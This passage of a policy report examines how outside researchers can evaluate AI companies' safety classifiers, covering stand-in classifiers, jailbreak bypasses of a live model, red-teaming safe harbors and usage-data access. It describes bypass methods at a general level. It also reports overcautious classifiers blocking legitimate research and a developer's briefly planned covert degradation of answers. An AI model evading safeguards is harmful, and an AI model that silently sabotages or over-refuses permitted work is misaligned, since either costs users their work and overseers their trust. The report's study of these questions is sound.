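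Waibl and colleagues found another problem with testing on synthetic prompts. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers concluded that the small model was picking up traces of the other model's style. After they paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A similar effect could have raised the score of Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

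### Is any released classifier the production one?

Companies have released many classifiers. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* describes a 12-billion-parameter classifier that reads text and images and can score a user's prompt or a model's reply. An outsider who has its weights still doesn't know which safeguards Meta runs around its own chatbot. Mariaccia and colleagues wrote that the classifiers large AI providers deploy "remain inaccessible for independent evaluation". Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic does not offer them separately from its models.

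OpenAI has been clearer than most about how its open models relate to its internal safeguards. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the released models as an "open-weight implementation" of an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner also works from a written policy, so OpenAI can change the policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often starts a new product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

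OpenAI's biology safeguards use two checks in production, and Safety Reasoner is the second, slower one. OpenAI uses the same two-stage arrangement for self-harm. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power. A researcher who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets a model related to Safety Reasoner, without the first check or OpenAI's settings.

OpenAI also published a rare direct comparison between the released models and the internal one, Safety Reasoner, in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The larger released model and Safety Reasoner almost tie on a public moderation dataset from 2022, with scores of 82.9% and 82.8%, so an outsider with only that dataset would have judged them equal. Safety Reasoner leads by 81.3% to 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to an open chatbot,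 and by 52.2% to 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, where a classifier must apply several policies to each text and get all of them right.

Hartmann and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe OpenAI's public moderation service as ChatGPT's hate speech filter. But OpenAI uses a specially trained version on shared ChatGPT conversations, so the error rates they report may not hold for those conversations.

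### What carries over from a copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that proprietary developers frequently adopt methods from open models and that improvements in closed systems inform open research. McKenzie and colleagues expect their qualitative findings to hold for stronger pipelines than theirs, and they have some evidence for this. They applied the same general approach to Claude Opus 4, with Anthropic's approval, and to GPT-5, and found weaknesses in both. The companies acknowledged the problem and fixed some of the weaknesses. However, one technique that had worked well on the copy was ineffective against Opus 4. The lesson that developers should test each layer separately also applied to the production systems, although the success rates differed.

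Other design lessons seem likely to transfer because they concern how the parts fit together. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make refusals look alike, so that a user cannot tell which layer blocked a request. This advice does not depend on which classifier a company uses. The finding that general models beat specialised ones is less reliable, since a new generation of guard models overturned it for plain requests within about a year.

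A design lesson from a copy can also fail to carry over because the copy has a different structure. The FAR.AI output classifier reads the finished reply without the user's query, whereas Anthropic's 2026 design scores the two together. McKenzie and colleagues withheld the query from their output classifier so that a trick that fooled the first classifier would not reach the second. Anthropic's researchers wanted to catch replies that look harmless without the query. Both reasons are sensible, and outsiders could compare the designs on a stand-in by running the same attacks against both.

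Thresholds do not transfer from one classifier to another. The Gemma 2 pipeline blocked a query when the probability of "yes" passed about 4.7%, and a reply when it passed about 1.1%. Those values depend on how Gemma 2 assigns probabilities and on the 4,000 harmless queries used to set them.

A pipeline's measured robustness depends on the share of queries it refuses. McKenzie and colleagues chose a 15% refusal rate to favour the defender, and they call it impractically high for most uses. Anthropic reports flagging 0.05% of live traffic. The two rates come from different kinds of queries, but one is 300 times the other, and a pipeline misses more attacks as it refuses fewer queries. Outsiders could not set a threshold for a 0.05% rate with 4,000 queries, because it would allow only two refusals. However, Anthropic trained its classifiers for the task, and they may be much stronger than a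 prompted general model. The copy's robustness figures could therefore be too high or too low for the real system.

The copy also has no monitoring or account bans. McKenzie and colleagues write that, without Anthropic's approval, they would have lost their account because of the volume of harmful queries in their experiments on Claude. An attack that needs thousands of attempts is practical on a copy, but against a live product the attacker would have to avoid detection or keep opening new accounts.

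### Checking a copy against the original

A developer could make stand-ins much more informative without publishing any weights. It would need to report the refusal rate of a named production version on a public collection of conversations and state which safeguard layers were switched on. WildChat has about a million conversations, so a classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 500 of them. That is enough for outsiders to set their own thresholds to the same rate and compare classifiers at a refusal rate that a company would accept.

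They would also need the policy text. OpenAI has shown that it can publish rules in a form a classifier can use. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. If OpenAI ran Safety Reasoner with the same text on a public dataset and published the results, any difference from gpt-oss-safeguard's results on that dataset would come from the classifiers rather than their rules.

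Error rates alone would still not show that a copy behaves like the original, because two classifiers can miss the same number of prompts while missing different ones. Suppose each misses 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share two or three misses on average. If they shared 40, an attack that beat one would probably beat the other. The developer can count the shared misses, since it can download the copy and run it privately. It could then publish only three totals, the misses for each classifier and the misses they share, without revealing which prompts got through.

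Even the totals carry some risk. A copy with the same blind spots is useful to researchers, but attackers can also practise on it, which is why McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to publicly release models closely related to their production classifiers. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing how a design change affected its own system. For example, if adding the user's query to the output classifier cut misses by a third in production, outsiders could make the same change to their copy and check whether its misses fell by a similar share.

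## Testing live products through the public interface

A researcher can study the original system rather than a copy by opening an account and sending prompts to the product. The replies come from the company's own model, behind its own classifiers, at the thresholds it uses in production. But the researcher sees only what a customer sees, and many of the most useful experiments break the company's rules.

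### What an ordinary account reveals

A tester with an account can record which prompts a product answers, repeat them to see how often the outcome changes, and try them on a competitor's product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists outside studies of this kind that found weaknesses when users wrote in languages with little training data, and others that removed a model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer sells.

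Outsiders can also measure false alarms on public text at modest cost. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a conversation with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 3.5 cents. A tester could replay 2,000 conversations from WildChat for about $70 and, at a flag rate of 5%, would see about 100 notices. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 100 notices would take about 200,000 conversations and $7,000. The tester could then read each flagged conversation and judge whether the flag was fair.

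Replaying WildChat conversations would give a false positive rate for WildChat's users, who may ask about different things than Claude's users do, but it would not measure how many attacks get through. Any large set of real conversations contains some harmful requests, so replaying one in bulk could set off the company's monitoring.

When a live product refuses a request, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model itself declined, or the interface cut the answer short, as Longpre and colleagues point out. The cause matters because a developer would retrain the model if it had declined, but adjust the classifier if a filter had caught the prompt. SecureBio could tell model refusals from classifier blocks only because it tested OpenAI's model with the classifiers off.

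Fable 5's notices help outside researchers by showing that a classifier acted, but they do not show less visible measures, such as the cautious instructions that Anthropic's systems can add to a system prompt. The notices also help attackers work on one layer of safeguards at a time, which is why McKenzie and colleagues want all refusals to look alike.

Test results also go out of date. Researchers often need continuing access to a fixed version of a model, according to Longpre and colleagues, but developers change and retire the versions they sell. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. A false positive rate measured in the launch week would have been wrong after that change. Anthropic announced it, but companies do not announce every change. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic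 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that developers complained earlier that year that Anthropic had quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

### How much a bypass proves

The June withdrawal began with an outside test, in which researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

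Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the bypass as minor. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique reached only into the margin, where answers are blocked as a precaution. Customers cannot see where the margin ends, so a tester who gets past a block does not know whether the developer seriously wanted to prevent that answer.

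Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but it supported the claim with a comparison that anyone with Amazon's prompts and a few accounts could repeat. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the one exploit.

Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill and effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Outsiders can estimate all four at least roughly from the public interface. Such a score would be more informative than the usual count of prompts that got through, which gives a trivial answer the same weight as a dangerous one.

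Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But one report of a jailbreak led to every user losing the product for more than two weeks. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to want such reports made privately.

### Terms of service and account bans

Most jailbreak research on live products breaks the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the published policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that all seven had a usage policy. The team also checked whether each company gave researchers deeper access than customers get, ran a researcher access programme or a bug bounty, promised researchers legal protection, explained how it enforced its policy, gave reasons for blocking a request, and heard appeals.

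| Company | Protection for outside researchers | Appeals process | Suspensions of researchers known to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None |
| Google | None | No | None |
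| Cohere | Permission for stress testing, without a legal promise | No | None |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, the most |

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often even though it had an appeals process, so having one shows little about how a company treats researchers. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the review, had helped show that Midjourney's product reproduced other people's images. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts is difficult because Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses. Its terms at the time warned anyone who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You".

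Researcher access programmes did not offer a reliable way round the rules. Many did not notify rejected applicants, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research and got no reply. A researcher could either wait for an answer that might never come or break the rules and risk losing an account they might also need for unrelated work.

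The evidence for a chilling effect comes from informal conversations among people who already do this research, and the reviewers acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether. They also withhold the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how common suspensions were, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They do show that most of the research concerned OpenAI's models, which are widely used and easy to query, and Meta's Llama, which researchers can run on their own computers without fear of a ban. Researchers also reported choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble, and some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

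Some of the table is now out of date. Anthropic, for which the reviewers found no appeals process, now hears appeals in large numbers.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue them. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and would make no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

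The main difference between the proposal and the protections of the time is who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers could not rely on their protection after publishing findings that embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that researchers could use to defend themselves in court.

The paper sketches a technical safe harbor that would protect researchers' accounts. Researchers register a project in advance, giving their institution, their account key, the sensitive topics they plan to test and a timetable. When monitoring flags an account, the company looks for a registration and can suspend the account as usual if there is none. Otherwise, it checks whether the institution is genuine, the violations match the plan, and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can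 appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about 30 days. Universities or non-profits could also approve researchers on the companies' behalf and answer for any misuse.

Attackers could pose as researchers. This is a minor problem for the legal promise, because someone who uses a model to build a weapon breaks the conditions and gets no protection. It is a bigger problem for the technical promise, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open while it checks the paperwork may be leaving an attacker with access. Registration reduces this risk but favours people at recognised institutions, and an artist like Southen might not qualify. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

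A technical safe harbor would also leave the classifiers running. Researchers who want to test those classifiers need only protection from a ban, but studying what the model would do without them requires access to a version with the classifiers removed, which neither promise provides.

### What companies and regulators did

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and in January 2024 extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It is the only company Longpre and colleagues credit with changing its terms in response, and they found the new scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise, according to their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates then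 signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Leading AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few had kept that pledge, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The researchers had less success with the US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. Campaigners asked it to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, including research on biased or sexually explicit output. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favour of specific protections, but the Office denied the request in October 2024. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). According to Law360's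 *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

The refusal helped researchers in one respect, because the Office concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves break Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the decision a partial win, although its authors had campaigned for the exemption and have a reason to emphasise the good news. They warn that the anti-hacking law could still apply. Security researchers are better off because the same rulemaking renewed their exemption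 (Federal Register, 2024). The next review is due in 2027.

In the latest attempt, HackerOne, which ran Anthropic's bug bounty, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, a standard text that companies can use to authorise AI testing (HackerOne 2026). CyberScoop reports that it builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging security researchers who act in good faith. But HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes a safe harbor of this kind as an organisation's statement that it will not take legal action itself. It therefore protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and a promise not to sue does not by itself stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

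Researchers are in a better position in 2026 than in 2024, but they still depend on each company's goodwill. They have a ready-made text, a favourable reading of one statute and OpenAI's broader promise, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against getting round their safeguards still apply.

### Research credits and bug bounties

Companies also help pay for outside research. OpenAI gives researchers subsidised credits, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives people working on AI safety and alignment free credits for its API, the interface through which programs query a model. The program does not offer non-public or experimental models. Credits make a study that sends hundreds of thousands of prompts affordable, but the classifiers stay in place, and a participant who wants to jailbreak Claude still needs the prior authorisation that Anthropic's usage policy requires.

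Bug bounties authorise attacks within limits that the company sets. Anthropic ran an early programme with a $15,000 reward and another before launching Fable 5. Testers in the second programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one within a brief testing window. Hours of effort are therefore a poor measure of robustness unless readers also know how skilled the testers were.

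After the Amazon report, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its review. The announcement gives no payment scale or publication terms. Publication terms matter because a bounty hunter without a right to publish works more like a contractor than an independent tester. In ordinary software security, the finder of a flaw usually keeps it quiet for an agreed period while the company fixes it, and may then publish. Longpre and colleagues found no such shared understanding about jailbreaks. Researchers did not know whether to publish the finding, the method or the prompts, or whether to warn the company first.

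Bounties also reward people for finding jailbreaks that a company's classifiers miss, but not for finding harmless questions that the classifiers wrongly block. The burden a safeguard places on ordinary users depends on those wrongly blocked questions. Academics could collect them with research credits and without trying to bypass anything, so false alarms are perhaps the most practical subject for an outsider with no special permission.

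### Safeguards that block the researchers

In Fable 5's 319-page system card, which covers the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic disclosed that it would also limit the model's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic's terms already barred people from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company did not want to help the people most willing to break those terms.

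Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, this one would be invisible to users. According to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would weaken the answers. It could alter the prompt, add steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small part of the model.

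Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Like its other averages, this figure doesn't show how concentrated the effect is. If one conversation in a thousand concerned training large models, that rate could mean that the limits weakened nearly a third of those conversations.

The policy quickly drew criticism from people who disagree about much else. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This is the most serious problem for outside testing, because a hidden block produces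 a low score that looks like a real result, whereas researchers can report a visible block as a gap in the data.

Anthropic reversed the hidden part within about a day. It apologised, told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the explanation from Anthropic's developer account: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that this takes time, and that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner with few false positives. Under the new arrangement, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

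The explanation is plausible and describes a real conflict between keeping safeguards secure and letting outsiders study them. But the reversal removed only the secrecy, and Anthropic still restricts the same kind of request. Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Outsiders learned of the hidden limits only because Anthropic described them in the system card. A tester who noticed that Fable 5 did badly at designing a training run would have had no way to tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened it.

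Biologists faced a similar but visible restriction. Anthropic's August 2026 *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research because it still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The pharmacology student's question about nerve agents is a toxicology question, so it might well have gone to the weaker model too.

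### Should outside researchers get the same models as insiders?

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted to an online forum in mid-2026, argues for "model access parity", meaning that outside safety researchers should be able to use the same models as employees of the leading AI companies, with similar freedom. Its immediate concern is working with the models rather than testing them. If AI systems come to do most research, people with weaker systems will fall behind however talented they are.

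The argument depends on how fast AI speeds up research. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model multiplies a researcher's output at time T, and suppose outsiders get each model after a delay d. Insiders then have an advantage of

U(T) / U(T − d).

If U grows exponentially, this ratio stays constant. If U grows faster than that, the ratio rises, and a delay that hardly matters today becomes a serious handicap. In the AI Futures model, the forecast used in the essay, insiders have a speed-up of 2.8 times in June 2028, compared with about 2 times for outsiders with a three-month delay. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, an advantage of about 20 to 1. According to the essay, the forecast probably overstates the gap, because it concerns software research and outsiders often do other work, and equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff.

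Those figures are only as reliable as the forecast, but part of the argument doesn't depend on them. Outsiders had nearly equal access until recently, and according to the essay, the precedent companies set now will probably be hard to change later.

It lists five possible causes of unequal access, from most to least serious: companies never release their best models, they release them late, safeguards get in the way, prices are too high or rate limits too strict, and outsiders cannot fine-tune the models for their own tasks. The author was relaxed about safeguards and had seen no outside safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work.

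Commenters soon complained. One researcher in AI control, which aims to prevent harm from models that may be untrustworthy, called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for that work, even on Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Fable 5 blocked conceptual work "reasonably often" over about five days of use, including just reviewing documents. Another user found that Fable 5 refused work on toy models whenever it involved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and stopped using it for such work, fearing it would silently sabotage the requests it did accept.

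Other reports conflicted with these. One user had worked on small models for about two million tokens without a single block, while taking care to use neutral language. Another tried to reproduce a refusal and found that the safeguard triggered in the chat product, but not through Claude Code or the API, when the model wrote about spiking neural networks, a brain-inspired design. Commenters suggested that the biology classifier was responsible, or that something earlier in a long conversation had triggered the safeguard, but none of them could tell which. These few anecdotes cannot establish how often the safeguards block legitimate research, but they show how little even expert users can learn about a classifier from its refusals.

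Several commenters challenged the argument. One doubted that companies would hold back their best models, since they need the revenue. The author put the chance that Fable's generation would be the last on general sale at perhaps 10%, and suggested that companies could keep growing by selling existing models more widely or entering other businesses. Another commenter welcomed less public access as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should keep their access.

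The sharpest dispute was over whether an organisation with special access should keep it secret. Some thought it should, because disclosure would attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the company for the same treatment. Others replied that declining a request takes a company almost no effort, and that independent evaluators should be free to say publicly when a safeguard prevents them from doing their job. A commenter from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that being permanently subject to Fable 5's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research ability. According to one reply, Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no version of Fable 5 without the strict AI research classifiers.

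Nobody had a convincing plan for getting equal access. Senior company employees had said that better security at outside organisations would help most. But Anthropic gave early access to its strongest models to organisations that run critical software, not to those with the best security, and the export controls then made nationality the obstacle. Developers already relax cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users through application schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for AI research.

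Even if outsiders won the argument for equal access, that access would not necessarily let them study safeguards. Another commenter distinguished using a model for research from studying the model itself, which requires other tools, such as a view of its internal workings. For production safeguards, the most valuable tool is a comparison of the model with safeguards on and off, like the one SecureBio was able to make. That comparison requires both versions, so a researcher with only the unguarded version of even the most powerful model could not make it.

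## Usage data and enforcement records

A tester with an account can read only their own conversations. Studying how a safeguard affects other users requires access to their conversations, and the companies hold nearly all of them. Outsiders have had to rely on chats that volunteers agreed to publish and summaries that developers write. In 2026 Anthropic also let three outside teams query its usage data.

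### Public collections of conversations

Many of the experiments on classifiers use WildChat, a collection of conversations with two free chatbots that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, hosted on Hugging Face. In return for free access, the researchers asked visitors twice for permission to publish what they typed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the second notice: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." About half of the million or so conversations in the first release are in English. Because Hugging Face is a site for people who work with AI models, its visitors probably know more about the technology than most ChatGPT users do.

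LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size, came from a website where visitors tried and compared chatbots from different makers. The French government runs a similar site and publishes the conversations under an open licence, according to *compar:IA* (2026), though nobody may use the replies of proprietary models to train other models.

People type different things when they are first asked for permission to publish their chats, a problem *ShareChat* (2025) calls observer bias. Someone who has agreed to publication is unlikely to ask for help with a crime they mean to commit. But a visitor to a free chatbot has no paid account to lose, and may try things they would not try on their own subscription. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so researchers cannot correct for either.

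The ShareChat collection avoids the problem by gathering conversations that users had already made public. Its weakness is that people choose which conversations to share. It also contains few conversations with Claude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 911 among the 129,584 in one version of the collection. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers, fewer than one of those 911 would trigger a flag on average.

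Public collections also contain little information about accounts. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses. After removing addresses that several people seemed to share, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. The paper also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, because large numbers of identical prompts, apparently sent by software, had overwhelmed the ordinary chats. That makes sense for a study of how people talk to chatbots, but a company's abuse team looks for this kind of repeated, automated use and follows individual accounts for weeks.

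Existing collections of conversations are also limited by their size. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, a million conversations contain about ten attempts. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project that pooled seven existing collections and still had only 24,521 conversations. At that rate, they would probably contain no attempts at misuse.

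Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States shared over a year, but it publishes only totals. These totals depend heavily on definitions. Conversations mainly about health make up 10.2%, but the share rises to 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for health content, including emotional support. Counts of misuse have the same problem, and misuse is harder to define than health.

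### What developers publish about usage

The companies' own studies are far larger. Nordqvist (2026), in *What Google's new AI study tells us*, reports that Google analysed 15 million anonymised conversations from over 150 countries. In September 2025, OpenAI released *How people are using ChatGPT*, which it called the largest study to date of consumer ChatGPT use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that in OpenAI's newer figures writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests after July 2024, and practical advice became the largest category at 28.1%.

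The companies design these studies to answer economic questions. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations over seven days and kept "only conversations that are actually about work", according to a staff member quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Such a filter removes most of what a safeguards researcher would want to see. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content, although it is common in WildChat-style data. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what the companies report.

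### Anthropic's pilot with three outside teams

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a programme that goes some way towards an independent source. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR each studied their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers.

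The teams studied conversations through Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, and Claude answers each one for every conversation in the sample. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open questions into clusters, which Claude names and describes. The software drops or merges clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic's staff read the remaining labels before releasing them. The conversations never leave Anthropic's servers. Stanford's team received 891 clusters, with their sizes and the overlaps between them, instead of 249,834 conversations.

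Anthropic funded an attempt by privacy specialists at Imperial College London to identify a user from the released data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, and identified nobody. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases from the project's own text. Readers can also work out some small counts that the tool suppresses. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic does not consider such a leak harmful unless it exposes a person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

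This kind of privacy reduces accuracy because nobody can read the conversations to check whether Claude answered the questions well. The teams tested their questions on WildChat instead. For the Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Claude's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations for each facet. Agreement began at 56%, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100%. Ten correct labels out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 74%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the team had tuned its wording on those same conversations.

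Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because of a suspected fault in its wording. Outside the pilot, companies and outsiders also use WildChat to set classifier thresholds, and a threshold that blocks very few WildChat conversations may block more of the professional questions people bring to Claude.

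### What the teams found, and who chose the topics

Shao and colleagues found that people bring Claude more consequential work than earlier research had suggested. Of the conversations with an assessable task, 56% involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Users directed the work in 72% of conversations, and nearly half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request. None of the study's 17 facets was dedicated to safeguards.

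The Oxford team studied how people feel while using Claude. Its early result closest to the subject of safeguards is that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. The finding does not separate refusals from disagreements, or good refusals from bad ones. A pharmacology student refused by mistake and an attacker refused correctly would both push back.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Its preliminary result is that newer models save more. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from only seven colleagues, but the author could check 100 random messages to confirm that people had typed them. In the pilot, METR used the tool on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations but could read none of them. It checked Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an older study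 of developers, and the two correlated. As of early December 2026, neither METR nor Oxford had finished its write-up.

Anthropic picked teams it already knew and trusted, because they had expertise it lacked. The teams chose their own topics, but Anthropic's staff helped word the questions, its lawyers and privacy team approved them, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on which results to release. Anthropic could ask the teams to change their work to protect privacy, confidential information and accuracy, or to withhold material that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

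*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies a stricter standard to social media companies, listing mandatory review before publication as an example of active non-compliance with European data-access law. Anthropic reviewed the write-ups in its pilot, though it reports asking only for corrections to how they described its method.

### Could the same tool be used to study safeguards?

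The pilot would have been a poor way to study safeguards. When Anthropic reviewed the results, it shared most clusters that described misuse but redacted or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards. In Stanford's open-ended results, the affected clusters covered 4.28% of conversations. That figure isn't a measure of how often people get past the safeguards, because Anthropic warns that cluster labels tend to describe the worst conversations in a group. Shao and colleagues describe the redaction more broadly, writing that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies.

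Random sampling is the more fundamental problem. If one conversation in 100,000 contained an attempt at serious misuse, a random sample of 250,000 would include only two or three, and the tool drops groups that small. Raising the minimum cluster size would better protect users' privacy but hide more rare events.

It would help to sample only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged, as Anthropic recommends for research on harm. If the company drew 250,000 conversations from those its production classifiers had flagged, an outside team could ask Claude whether the user in each one sought forbidden help, and so estimate the share of flags that were correct. The team would need to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, because Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. It would also need the decisions of Anthropic's human reviewers for comparison,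 since Claude may share the blind spots of classifiers that Anthropic built from Claude.

Such a study would still miss attacks that no classifier caught. Anthropic's right to withhold information that helps people break its rules would also clearly cover the study, so the company and the researchers would have to agree beforehand on what they could publish. They should easily agree to publish how many flags were right and how many were wrong.

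The programme may not grow quickly, because Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The company is asking researchers to register their interest while it decides how far to expand. The sample also left out business customers and API users, a gap that Strauss and colleagues had criticised in Anthropic's own usage studies the year before.

### What enforcement records would add

Records of warnings, bans and appeals show how the company responded to what people asked for in their conversations. With access to these records, an outsider could estimate numbers that no company publishes.

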